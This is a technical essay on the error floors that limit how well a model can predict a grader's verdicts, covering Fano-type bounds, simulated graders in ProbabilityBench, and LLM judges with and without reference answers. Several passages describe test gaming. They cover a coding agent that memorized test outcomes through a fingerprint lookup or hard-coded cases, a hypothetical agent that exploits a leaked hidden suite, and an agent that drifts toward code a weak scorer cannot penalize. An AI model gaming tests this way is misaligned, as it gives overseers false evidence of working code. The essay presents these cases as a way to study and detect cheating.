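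A clue can lower the floor in bits without lowering the Bayes error. Suppose the imitator learns how many tests the suite has, and longer suites are slightly more likely to include an empty list. The pass probability of type B then moves from 0.6 to either 0.55 or 0.65, with equal chance. The floor drops from 0.2913 to 0.2890 bits, but the Bayes error stays at 12% because "pass" is the best guess for type B either way. In general, a clue lowers the Bayes error only if it sometimes changes the best guess.

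The table compares this clue with several others, all about the suite:

| What the clue does | η for type B | Log-loss floor (bits) | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 0.6 | 0.291 | 12% |
| Gives the number of tests | 0.55 or 0.65 | 0.289 | 12% |
| Identifies a fifth of suites as lacking the test | 1 (a fifth of the time) or 0.5 | 0.240 | 12% |
| Names the suite's author, who may be careful or careless | 0.45 or 0.75 | 0.271 | 10.5% |
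| Gives the text of the exercise | 0.3 or 0.9 | 0.203 | 6% |
| Reveals the suite | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0% |

The third and fourth rows show that ranking clues by bits can give the opposite order from ranking them by errors prevented. Identifying a fifth of the suites provides 0.051 bits but prevents no errors, while the author's name provides 0.021 bits and prevents one error in eight. Which clue is better depends on whether the imitator has to supply probabilities or only guesses.

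Weak clues can also add up. Two independent clues, each as weak as the number of tests and both pointing towards an empty-list test, are just enough to change the guess for type B from "pass" to "fail". As the number of independent clues of the same kind grows, the Bayes error and the conditional entropy both fall towards zero at the same exponential rate. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) credits this result to Kanaya and Han.

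How much a clue lowers the floor depends on what the imitator already has. Neither an encrypted copy of the suite nor its key lowers the floor alone, but together they lower it by the full 0.291 bits, as in the XOR case. Testing clues one at a time and discarding those that don't help would therefore discard both.

Further reasoning about X, like features computed from X, has I(Y;W|X) = 0, so it cannot lower the floor. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) proves a version of this for language models that answer factual questions. However long a fixed model reasons, its answer cannot carry more information about the truth than the trained model already held. In the paper's experiments on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%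 when it could use a search tool. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged, and the model gave more wrong answers because it declined fewer questions.

Search results enlarge X, so they can lower the floor, whereas reasoning can only bring an imitator closer to the floor it already has. That can still be a large gain, and Zhao, Hooi and Ng allow for it by separating tasks limited by information from tasks limited by computation. Most of their questions cannot be answered by deduction, but careful reading of a submission's code can reveal the submission's type.

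### From bits to error rates

A floor in bits is hard to act on, and people usually want to know how many verdicts the imitator will get wrong. The conditional entropy does not determine the Bayes error, but it confines it to a range. For a pass-or-fail grader with Bayes error e, the range is

h⁻¹(H(Y|X)) ≤ e ≤ ½ H(Y|X)

Here h⁻¹ is the inverse of the binary entropy function. It takes a number of bits and returns the probability between 0 and one half that has that entropy. The lower bound is Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the 1950s. The upper bound is usually named after Hellman and Raviv, who published it in 1970, although Tebbe and Dwyer had a stronger version in 1968. In the example, an entropy of 0.291 bits puts the Bayes error between 5.1% and 14.6%, and its true value is 12%.

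Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond Fano's Inequality*, prove both bounds from one graph. At each input, let m be the smaller of η and 1 − η, which is the chance that the best guess is wrong. The entropy at that input is h(m) bits. The graph of h(m) against m is a concave curve that rises from 0 at m = 0 to 1 bit at m = ½, and each input is a point on it. The Bayes error e is the average of m over the inputs, and the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average of h(m). Because the curve is concave, the point (e, H(Y|X)) lies on or below it and on or above the straight line that joins its ends. The curve gives Fano's bound, H(Y|X) ≤ h(e), and the line gives Hellman and Raviv's, H(Y|X) ≥ 2e.

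Every Bayes error from the lower bound to the upper bound is possible for some grader, so neither bound can be improved without more information. A grader is at the lower bound, given by Fano's inequality, when all its verdicts are equally uncertain. With m = 5.1% at every input, the entropy is 0.291 bits and the Bayes error is 5.1%. A grader is at the upper bound when 29.1% of its verdicts are coin flips and the rest are certain, which gives the same entropy but a Bayes error of 14.6%. The running example is near the upper bound because 70% of its verdicts are certain and the others, with η = 0.6, are close to coin flips. Graders that depend on a hidden edge case will often be near the upper bound too, since the edge case decides the verdict on a few submissions and doesn't affect the rest.

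The range is narrow when the entropy is close to 0 or 1 and widest at 0.722 bits, where the Bayes error can be anywhere from 20% to 36.1%. Other measures of uncertainty can narrow the range. Sason and Verdú list Cover and Hart's result that, for two verdicts, twice the squared-error floor lies between the Bayes error e and 2e(1 − e). In the example that floor is 0.072, so the Bayes error must lie between 7.8% and 14.4%. Sason and Verdú's own bounds, which use a family of related measures instead of the conditional entropy, are also generally tighter.

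In practice, an imitator's measured log loss often has to stand in for H(Y|X). The log loss is at least H(Y|X), so half of it is still an upper bound on the Bayes error. But putting it into Fano's inequality can give a false lower bound. For example, an imitator that ignored the code and always forecast the overall pass rate of 68% would have a log loss of 0.904 bits. Fano's inequality would turn this into a minimum error of 32%, although an imitator that reads the code well is wrong only 12% of the time.

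Because both bounds rise with the conditional entropy, engineers often choose input features by their mutual information with the label. Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues consider this a reasonable way to reduce the error rate, although the table of clues contains an exception. They also show that it can fail badly when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, and propose instead using an entropy weighted by the severity of each kind of mistake.

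### Graders with more than two verdicts

Some graders award one of several marks. Fano's inequality for M possible marks follows from the chain-rule identity, with a flag F in the place of Z. The flag is 1 if the imitator's guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) sets the proof as an exercise in this form, starting from

H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,F) + H(F|X) − H(F|X,Y)

The last term is zero, because X fixes the guess, and the guess and the mark together fix the flag. The middle term is at most h(e), the entropy of the flag for someone who knows only the error rate. In the first term, no uncertainty remains when the guess is right. When it is wrong, M − 1 marks are left, with an entropy of at most log₂(M − 1). Therefore

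H(Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

*Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) points out that the right-hand side is the exact maximum of the conditional entropy at a given error rate. The entropy alone therefore cannot give a better lower bound on the error.

Many papers use a simplified version for marks that are all equally common. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give it as

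e ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M

where I is the mutual information between the mark and the guess. It is convenient but loses accuracy when M is small. With two verdicts the right-hand side is −I, which is never above zero, so it is useless for a pass-or-fail grader. It can be loose even for large M. For a stranger's birthday, with 365 equally likely dates and no information, it gives a minimum error of 88.3%, while the full inequality gives the true figure of 99.7%.

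Half the conditional entropy is still a valid upper bound with many marks, but it can exceed 100%. Feder and Merhav published a sharper one in 1994. If k marks are equally likely and the others impossible, the uncertainty is log₂ k bits and the best guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k. Plotting these points for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and joining neighbours with straight lines, gives a curve below which the conditional entropy cannot fall. In the notation that Peters and colleagues use for the theorem, with e between (k − 1)/k and k/(k + 1),

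H(Y|X) ≥ log₂ k + k(k + 1) log₂((k + 1)/k) · (e − (k − 1)/k)

For k = 1 this is H(Y|X) ≥ 2e, so it does not improve on Hellman and Raviv's bound for a pass-or-fail grader. In *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information*, Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik (2018) trace the result to Kovalevsky, followed by Tebbe and Dwyer, and then Feder and Merhav.

Take an examiner who awards five marks equally often, and a visible input that provides 1 bit about the mark. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ 5 − 1 = 1.322 bits. The bounds on the Bayes error are then:

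| Bound | Limit on the Bayes error |
|---|---|
| Fano, simplified | At least 13.9% |
| Fano, full | At least 25.3% |
| Feder and Merhav | At most 59.2% |
| Hellman and Raviv | At most 66.1% |

Even the best pair leaves a range of 34 percentage points. The lower end applies to an examiner for whom one mark always stands out and the other four are equally unlikely. The upper end applies when X always narrows the mark down to two or three equally likely candidates. Hledík and colleagues prove that the upper bound is reached only when the remaining candidates are equally likely. They also tighten this bound for cases where records show how often each predicted mark is wrong, by applying it to each predicted mark separately and averaging the results. This helps most when some marks are easy to predict and others are not. *Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds* (2014) derives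 tighter bounds with a different method, but says that Feder and Merhav's is easier to interpret because it depends directly on the information lost.

### The floor belongs to a distribution of cases

A grader's floor depends on which inputs occur, because the Bayes error and the conditional entropy are averages over those inputs. Both change when the mix of inputs changes, even if the grader treats each input as before. Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues define a classification task as a pair, the distribution of inputs and the function η, and treat both measures as properties of that pair.

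Suppose type B rises from 30% to 60% of submissions, type A falls from 50% to 20%, and type C stays at 20%. The Bayes error becomes 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, and the log-loss floor becomes 0.6 × 0.971 = 0.583 bits. Both double, although the suites, the grading rule and each type's pass probability are unchanged.

Filtering submissions with an imitator changes the mix. If the imitator keeps only the submissions it predicts will pass, type C disappears, and types A and B make up 62.5% and 37.5% of the rest. The Bayes error among the accepted submissions is then 0.375 × 0.4 = 15%, up from 12% before filtering. The error rises even though the imitator makes no avoidable mistakes, because removing the easy failures leaves the hard cases as a larger share. An error rate measured on all submissions therefore understates the error rate on the accepted ones.

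Filtering on an exact pass probability can lower the floor instead. An imitator that reported η and kept only the highest scores would choose type A every time, and its floor on those cases would be zero. Selection can raise or lower the floor, depending on whether the scores separate the uncertain cases from the safe ones.

Optimization goes further than filtering because it creates submissions to suit the imitator. The weak imitator gives types A and B the same score, 0.90, so a coding agent trained on its scores gets no extra reward for handling the empty list. If the shorter function is easier to write, the agent may drift towards it until the mix is 20% type A, 60% type B and 20% type C. The average score would stay at 0.72, while the real pass rate would fall from 68% to 56%.

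Meanwhile, the imitator's log loss rises from 0.502 to 0.882 bits. About three quarters of that increase, 0.291 bits, comes from a rise in the floor. Collecting more verdicts cannot undo that part, though the developers might try it if they attribute the increase to poor generalization. An imitator that could tell the two types apart would help. It would not directly lower the floor for the new mix, but it would reward the agent for writing type A and so restore the earlier mix.

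All of these changes affect how often each input occurs but not η(x), because the filter and the agent respond only to X. An agent that learns something about Z also changes η. Suppose the agent finds the hidden suite and omits the empty-list check only when the suite does not test for it. Then every type B submission passes, so the true η for type B is 1 and the floor is zero. An imitator trained on earlier verdicts would still give those submissions a 0.6 probability of passing, and its forecasts would look like a failure of the model to someone who did not know about the leak.

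## Simulated graders whose error floor is known exactly

The floors in the running example follow from invented pass probabilities, but a real grader's pass probabilities are rarely known. A submission usually gets one verdict, and a single pass is compatible with η = 1, η = 0.6 and even η = 0.1. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* points out that, for real data, the only bounds on the Bayes error available without further work are zero and the error rate of an existing classifier.

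Grading the same submission again may not help much. If the grader reruns the same hidden suite, only flaky tests can change the result, so the repeats measure grader noise but not the effect of the hidden data. Observing η would require drawing many new suites for the same submission. Some image datasets come closer to this by asking about 50 people to label each picture, but the share of votes is still an estimate, with a standard error of almost 6 percentage points for 50 votes at η = 0.8.

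In a simulation the researchers write the grader themselves, so they can calculate η(x) exactly. Dai and colleagues did this in ProbabilityBench, which has three simulated worlds: the acceptance of scientific papers, companies that may default on their debts, and a safety audit of an AI worker.

### How the exact probabilities arise

Each case starts from a latent state, a complete list of the factors that can affect the verdict. The researchers choose the probability of every state, and a fixed rule turns the state into a verdict. Another fixed rule determines which parts of the state appear in the memo that models read. Several states can therefore produce the same memo x, some ending in acceptance and others in rejection, and the pass probability is a ratio of two sums:

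η(x) = (total probability of the states that give memo x and acceptance) / (total probability of all states that give memo x)

In the peer-review world, a paper is theoretical, empirical or applied, and has eight quality factors: novelty, significance, technical validity, evidence, comparisons, robustness, reproducibility and clarity. Each factor has a level of 0, 1 or 2. The rule multiplies the levels by weights that depend on the type of paper and adds the results, plus 0.6 for each of two strong combinations. It then adds a random whole number between −5 and 5, called the residual, which is zero 72% of the time. The paper is accepted if the total is at least 11.5, unless it has a serious validity flaw. There are 216,513 combinations of type, levels and residual, few enough for a computer to sum over.

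No memo shows the residual, which represents variation in committee decisions that the listed factors don't explain. Dai and colleagues justify including it by citing real differences between independent conference committees.

One of their sample memos describes a theoretical paper with a sound argument and good evidence but little novelty. Its score under the published weights is 12.0, so it is accepted whenever the residual is zero or more, which has probability 0.86. If the memo omitted the novelty rating, the reader would have to average over all three levels of novelty. The other two levels make acceptance more likely, so η would rise to 0.93. If the memo also omitted the validity rating, η would be 0.80, because the memo would no longer rule out a weakness in validity. Hiding novelty makes this paper's verdict easier to predict, although it makes verdicts harder to predict across all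 papers.

The memos are in ordinary English, but each visible attribute value has its own fixed phrase. A reader can recover every visible attribute from the memo, and nothing else about the case influences the wording, so η is the same for the memo as for a table of attributes. Each memo also contains eight irrelevant details, such as the number of figures. These don't change the floor, but a model has to learn to ignore them.

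### Varying hidden information and noise separately

Dai and colleagues call their three settings Low, Medium and High, after the size of the floor. Low shows all eight factors, Medium hides novelty, and High hides novelty and technical validity. The last two columns below divide each floor with the chain-rule identity from the previous section, treating the residual as grader noise:

| Setting | Hidden factors | Bayes error | Entropy (bits) | Due to hidden factors | Due to the residual |
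|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 3.4% | 0.165 | 0 | 0.165 |
| Medium | Novelty | 9.1% | 0.280 | 0.115 | 0.165 |
| High | Novelty and validity | 10.9% | 0.361 | 0.196 | 0.165 |

Hiding validity adds less than two percentage points to the Bayes error, even though validity has a large weight in the score and a serious flaw forces rejection. The increase is small partly because the memo still shows the evidence rating, which is weak for 85% of papers with a serious flaw.

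The researchers can also change how often the residual differs from zero while leaving the memos as they are. The Bayes error then becomes:

| Setting | No residual | Residual as in the benchmark | Residual twice as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 7.5% | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| High | 9.2% | 10.9% | 12.5% |

With no residual and no hidden factors, the floor is zero because the memo determines the verdict. Hidden novelty alone produces a Bayes error of 7.5%, and the residual alone produces 3.4%. Together they produce 9.1%, which is less than the sum because noise adds fewer errors on papers whose verdict was already hard to guess.

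The table also contains two graders with similar floors but different causes. The Bayes error is 7.5% at Medium with no residual and 6.7% at Low with a doubled residual, so it would be hard to tell the graders apart by error rate alone. Showing the novelty rating would remove the first floor. It would not change the second, because the memo at Low already contains every factor.

### How far models are from the floor

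Dai and colleagues gave each of 16 models 25 memos with their outcomes, then asked for the probability of the outcome in new cases at Medium. Eight were ordinary generative language models. The others were decision models, which *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes as systems that output probabilities over a fixed set of answers without generating text. Two generative models had the smallest average KL divergence from the true probabilities, GPT-5.6 Terra in peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the other two worlds. Most of the models that offered the best quality for their price were decision models.

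A closer study of two models varied the number of examples. The figures below are the average KL divergence, or avoidable log loss, in the peer-review world, converted to bits:

| Model | No examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (a decision model) | 0.358 | 0.293 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (a generative model) | 0.287 | 0.593 |

The floor at Medium is 0.280 bits, so even with 50 examples about half of Jev's total log loss was avoidable. A forecaster who ignored the memos and always reported the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would have a KL divergence of 0.517 bits, the mutual information between memo and verdict. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than that. Its results varied widely between worlds and between random samples of cases, so the exact size of Luna's rise may not mean much. Still, extra verdicts don't guarantee better forecasts from a model that only reads them in its prompt. In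 the credit-risk world both models improved with more examples, and in the safety-audit world Jev barely changed.

In a separate accuracy comparison, logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, was trained on 50 examples, and a coding agent wrote a prediction program from the same 50. In peer review and credit risk, both methods were furthest from the best achievable accuracy at Low, where the floor is smallest. A low floor means that an excellent predictor exists, but 50 examples may be far too few to find it. Disagreeing with the Bayes predictor on an input also adds more error at Low, on average. The added error is |2η − 1|, and its average over all inputs is 1 minus twice the Bayes error. In peer review, that average is 93 percentage points at Low and 78 at High.

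An earlier simulation had the opposite result. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, generated images by passing random points through an invertible function. Such a function loses no information, so the images have the same Bayes error as the points, and a computer can calculate that error. Neural networks trained on 60,000 of these images came close to the floor when it was low and fell further behind as it rose. These networks had 1,200 times as many examples as in the later simulation, and the researchers made the task harder by spreading out each class until the classes overlapped, rather than by removing factors that a model would otherwise have to learn about. So the height of the floor is not enough to predict how close a model will get to it.

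### Testing the estimators themselves

Researchers can also use known floors to check methods for estimating unknown ones. Dai and colleagues tested two nearest-neighbour estimators, which judge how predictable a case is from the verdicts on similar cases and produce a range for the Bayes error. With 4,000 cases, the ranges often lay entirely above the true value, especially at Low. Larger samples closed the gap slowly, and removing the irrelevant details reduced it but did not eliminate it at Low. The likely cause is that, with so many attributes, even the nearest case is often not very similar.

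If an estimate of the error floor is too high, a developer whose imitator matches it may stop improving a model that still makes avoidable errors. People may also suspect a good model of cheating because its error is below the estimate.

Calibration measures have a similar weakness. Multicalibration error measures how far forecasts are systematically too high or too low within groups of cases. The researchers computed it for the true probabilities, whose real multicalibration error is zero, and got a positive number at every sample size. This happens because the measure takes the largest discrepancy over many groups, and chance always produces some. Sharma and colleagues handle a related problem by comparing a model's calibration error with the error a perfectly calibrated predictor would get on a sample of the same size.

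### What it means to beat the floor

An observed error below the floor has at least four possible explanations: the model saw the answers, it was lucky, it had more information than the evaluator thought, or the stated floor was wrong.

Dai and colleagues deliberately produced the first case by giving a coding agent the test cases with their outcomes and telling it to maximize accuracy on those cases. Many of its programs were right on all 500. One program in the credit-risk world stored a fingerprint of each memo with its outcome and looked up the answer. Its **realised accuracy**, the share of recorded outcomes it predicted correctly, was 100%, although the best achievable accuracy on those memos was 97.5%.

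The researchers then used the true probabilities to calculate the **expected accuracy** of the same predictions, which is the average probability that a prediction would be right if the outcome were drawn again for the same memo. The program scored 96.1%, below the ceiling. When the researchers deleted the file of answers, the program's realised accuracy fell to 83.8%.

Memorizing outcomes lowers expected accuracy because some of the recorded outcomes were unlikely. For a memo with η = 0.86, the Bayes predictor always guesses "accept" and is right 86% of the time. A program that copies the recorded outcome guesses "accept" with probability 0.86 and "reject" with probability 0.14, so it matches a fresh outcome with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%.

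Deleting the answer file does not catch every such program. One that the agent wrote for the safety-audit world used the best possible rule except in eleven test cases, listed in its code, where the less likely outcome had occurred. It scored 100% with or without the file. Each of those eleven outcomes had a probability of only 1 in 27, so predicting them lowered the program's expected number of correct answers out of 500 by 11 × (26/27 − 1/27), or 2.0 percentage points. This is the gap between its expected accuracy of 96.2% and the ceiling of 98.2%.

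Luck can plausibly explain a score above the ceiling only if the sample or the margin is small. If the ceiling is 90% and the test has 500 cases, the Bayes predictor's accuracy on the test has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so a score of 92% is unremarkable but 95% would be very surprising. If the ceiling is 97.5%, the chance of getting all 500 cases right without access to the answers is below 1 in 300,000. On a test of 20 cases, it could be as high as 60%.

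The third explanation is that the imitator has extra information. If an imitator of the peer-review grader learned each paper's novelty rating, it could score below the Medium floor without luck or memorization, because its real floor would be the one for Low. Its advantage would carry over to new papers as long as it kept getting the ratings. Memorized verdicts and luck do not carry over, so testing on new papers helps distinguish them from a leak of hidden data. Scoring against η(x) would not help distinguish them, because it measures how likely the guess is to be right given only the memo, which leaves out any benefit from the ratings.

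The fourth explanation can't apply in ProbabilityBench, but it is a serious possibility wherever the floor is an estimate. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* describes an image classifier whose error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was below the estimated floor in all four versions of the task. The researchers first suspected overfitting to the test set, but the classifier's error was still below the floor on a new set of similar images. They concluded that the labels and the floor came from different graders. The original labelers had started from search terms for full-size pictures, while the floor came from people who had seen only the shrunken versions and disagreed more often. When the researchers scored the classifier against the second group's labels, its error was at or slightly above the floor.

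This also affects the upper bound on the floor given by the error of the best existing classifier. Dai and colleagues note that the bound is valid only if that classifier has not overfitted the test set, and they think this is becoming harder to assume.

### Benchmarks with a built-in ceiling

Test designers can deliberately set a known ceiling on scores, so that a score above it is a sign of cheating. Dai and colleagues describe two benchmarks that do this. In CapBencher, by Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2026), each question has several valid answers and the answer key records one at random. CapCode, by Lodkaew, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to coding agents by randomizing the unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour.

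Suppose every question has two equally good answers and the answer key lists one of them at random. Even a model that knows both answers has an expected score of at most 50%. If it scores 80% on several hundred questions, it almost certainly had access to the key or trained on it. In the running example, the random suites produce a Bayes error of 12%, so a predictor without information about the suites has an expected accuracy of at most 88%. An imitator that predicted 97% of verdicts over thousands of new submissions would need some source of information about the suites.

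A ceiling of this kind works with real questions as well as simulated worlds, because the designer adds the randomness and knows exactly how much there is. But it only exposes cheating that lifts a score above the ceiling. A weak model that could honestly score 20% on the two-answer test might use memorized answers to reach 45% without being detected.

### What simulated graders cannot show

Dai and colleagues chose every weight and probability in their simulated worlds, and they chose which factors to hide so that the three settings would be well separated. The Bayes error of 3.4% to 10.9% in their peer-review world is therefore a result of their design, not evidence about real conferences. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* estimates a similar floor, 6.8% to 9.6%, for a real machine-learning conference, ICLR, for the years 2017 to 2023. But it takes the reviewers'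 scores as the visible input and assumes that the final decision is a random draw with a probability set by those scores, so a model that read only the paper would have a different floor.

Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* that simulated tests of floor estimators are too easy. Earlier tests often used bell-shaped distributions with at most eight dimensions, and researchers could usually find settings that made an estimator roughly accurate. They argue that success on such tests doesn't carry over to real data. This objection applies less to ProbabilityBench because the estimators mostly failed there, and failure on simple simulated data is a reason for caution with more complicated data. But the results don't show how large an estimator's error would be for a real grader, or whether its estimate would be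 too high or too low.

Even a simulation fitted closely to real data can have a different error floor from that data. Theisen and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 and calculated a Bayes error of 2.46% for its images. Classifiers had already reached 0.3% error on the real photographs. The calculation was correct for the generated images, but the generator had not captured what distinguishes the real ones.

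A real task description may hint at the hidden tests through its choice of examples or its emphasis, and nobody can list all such hints in advance. The fixed phrases in ProbabilityBench also remove these hints. In the simulated worlds, most factors are independent of one another and the residual is independent of all of them, so the visible input reveals relatively little about what is missing. The mix of cases also stays the same, whereas in real use a coding agent that trains on an imitator's scores would change it.

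The accuracy comparison gave each method only 50 verdicts, so it is weak evidence about how accurate an imitator would be if it learned from a large archive of verdicts.

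## Experiments that give or withhold the reference answer

In ProbabilityBench, a reader of the memo can estimate a hidden rating but can't be sure of it. A hidden reference answer may be different, because a good enough reader might be able to work it out from the question.

Suppose a grader marks answers to "What is 4,817 × 6,293?" against an answer key that contains 30,313,381. The question determines the key, so H(Z|X) = 0. The hidden data's share of the floor, I(Y;Z|X), cannot exceed H(Z|X), so it is also zero. An imitator that can't multiply will still mispredict many verdicts, but all of its avoidable loss is approximation or estimation error.

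Now suppose the question is "Name a prime number between 10 and 20", and the key accepts only one of 11, 13, 17 and 19, chosen at random. The question doesn't reveal which one, so H(Z|X) is 2 bits. An answer of 13 has a one in four chance of passing. Even a perfect imitator therefore has 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the verdict and is wrong 25% of the time.

Showing an imitator the key may not be enough to tell whether its loss came from approximation error or from the floor. If half of the submitted products are correct and the imitator can't tell which, its best forecast is that each has a one-half chance of being correct, and its log loss is 1 bit. If the key instead records one of two equally good answers at random, even an excellent imitator has a log loss of 1 bit. Showing the key reduces both losses to zero, although the first was entirely approximation error and the second was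 entirely the floor.

Real keys often mix the two, partly because they contain mistakes. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models. They found 15 that were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. If a grader follows a wrong key, an imitator that solves the problem correctly will mispredict the grader's verdicts. More mathematical skill would not help, because the imitator cannot infer the key's mistake from the question.

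### Usable information

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of what a limited reader can extract from an input. Let V be a family of predictors, and let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach from X. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest that any member can reach without X. The **usable information** is the difference:

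I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary mutual information. A smaller family has fewer predictors to choose from, so H_V(Y|X) is never below H(Y|X). The gap between them is the approximation error under log loss.

In the multiplication example, suppose again that half of the submitted products are correct, and that half of the wrong ones end in the wrong digit. The limit then depends on what the family can compute:

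| What the family can compute | H_V(Y\|X) in bits | Usable information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| No arithmetic | 1 | 0 |
| The last digit of the product | 0.689 | 0.311 |
| The whole product | 0 | 1 |

A family that can check the last digit rejects a quarter of the submissions with certainty. Two thirds of the rest are correct, so its loss is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits. The rows use the same submissions and differ only in the amount of computation. Processing X can therefore increase usable information, although it never increases ordinary mutual information.

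The gap between the true floor and the limit for real models can reach its maximum. A pseudorandom function combines an input with a secret number and returns bits that look like coin flips to anyone with realistic computing power who lacks the secret. Suppose a grader uses such a function, with one fixed 128-bit secret, to choose the accepted answer to every true-or-false question. Because the secret is fixed, each question determines its accepted answer, so H(Z|X) = 0 and the floor is zero.

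An imitator with unlimited computing power could test every possible secret against past verdicts, and somewhat more than 128 verdicts would usually leave only one candidate. Because the secret is 128 bits long, Jeon and colleagues' result on ideal learners implies an average loss of at most 0.01 bits per verdict over 12,800 verdicts. But if the function is secure, any practical imitator's loss would stay at about 1 bit per verdict.

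*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) defines information relative to an observer with limited computing time. It separates the structure that the observer can learn from data, called epiplexity, from a remainder that looks random to it. Pseudorandom output, like real coin flips, belongs almost entirely to the remainder. An experiment with practical models therefore could not distinguish this grader from one that flips a coin for each question. Only someone who knew how the grader worked could say that its floor was zero.

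### Judges with and without an expert's answer

Most experiments with reference answers use a language model that is prompted to mark answers but not trained on the grader's past verdicts. Some of its errors can therefore come from not knowing the grader's standards, which a model trained on those verdicts could learn.

Krumdick and colleagues recruited nine analysts from a financial services company, who wrote 160 questions about business and finance with full reference answers. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references, then collected 1,200 answers by having six language models answer all 200 questions.

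Human annotators then marked every answer three times. They could see the reference and were told to assume it was correct, so they were graders with hidden data. Their marks were noisy even though they all had the same reference. All three marks agreed on a definite verdict for only 54% of the answers. The researchers used the consensus verdict and dropped the 14% of answers that had no clear consensus, which presumably made the remaining verdicts easier to predict.

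Five of the six models then served as judges, with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with the human reference. The researchers measured agreement with the human verdicts by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table separates the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had failed:

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, human reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, human reference |
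|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Seeing the reference answer raised κ by 0.12 to 0.23 on questions the judge had solved and by 0.47 to 0.65 on questions it had failed. Some of these estimates are rough, with a margin of about ±0.14 for GPT-4o on the questions it had failed. κ also depends on how common each verdict is, so the solved and failed columns are not directly comparable. But each gain compares judgements of the same answers, and for all five judges the gain was larger on the questions they had failed.

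This pattern suggests that judges need the references mostly because they lack the skill to solve the problems. If the references mainly recorded arbitrary choices, a judge that could solve a problem would need its reference almost as much as one that could not. The analysts also designed their questions to have unambiguous answers.

In a more direct comparison, the researchers took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and gave all five judges its answers as references. Overall agreement was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.69 with the human references. GPT-4o had written its answers from the questions alone, so anyone with access to GPT-4o could have produced them from X. They therefore cannot lower the floor, yet they provided about two thirds of the gain in agreement that the human references gave. On questions that the judge itself had failed, they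 provided 0.30 of the 0.35 gain.

The comparison does not cover the questions that GPT-4o failed, which were about a third of the finance set. The remaining gain of 0.08 could be due to chance, but some of it may come from information found only in the reference. The annotators were instructed to fail an answer whose intermediate steps disagreed with the reference, and to decide for themselves whether any missing detail was crucial. Someone who can solve the problem may not be able to guess which steps and details the reference includes.

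A judge's own answer also follows from X, but writing one first changed how well GPT-4o picked the correct answer from a pair. On questions GPT-4o had solved, κ rose from 0.78 to 0.86 because the extra computation made information usable. On questions it had failed, κ fell from 0.30 to 0.16 because it was judging against a wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B did not follow this pattern when marking single answers, and agreed somewhat more with the experts if they wrote a reference first, even on questions they had failed.

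All of these judges date from 2024. If the reference answer helps mainly because the judges can't solve some of the questions themselves, the gain should shrink as models learn to solve more of them, but any gain due to the error floor would remain.

### Sources and references are different kinds of hidden data

The opposite pattern appears when the hidden data is a document whose contents can't be inferred from the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that received three passages and a question about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages did not allow an estimate, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three attempts, but it found the error once it had the passages. The reply is careful and plausible, and it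 would have been correct if the passages had not mentioned cost.

The researchers tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims they flagged and the share of good claims they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Supplying the documents improved scores far more than using a more expensive judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

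We would expect this result if the documents supplied missing information, but it doesn't prove that they did. Kumar and colleagues call it a plateau over a narrow range of judges, not a bound. A model that knew more about the world could recognize more of the false claims without the documents.

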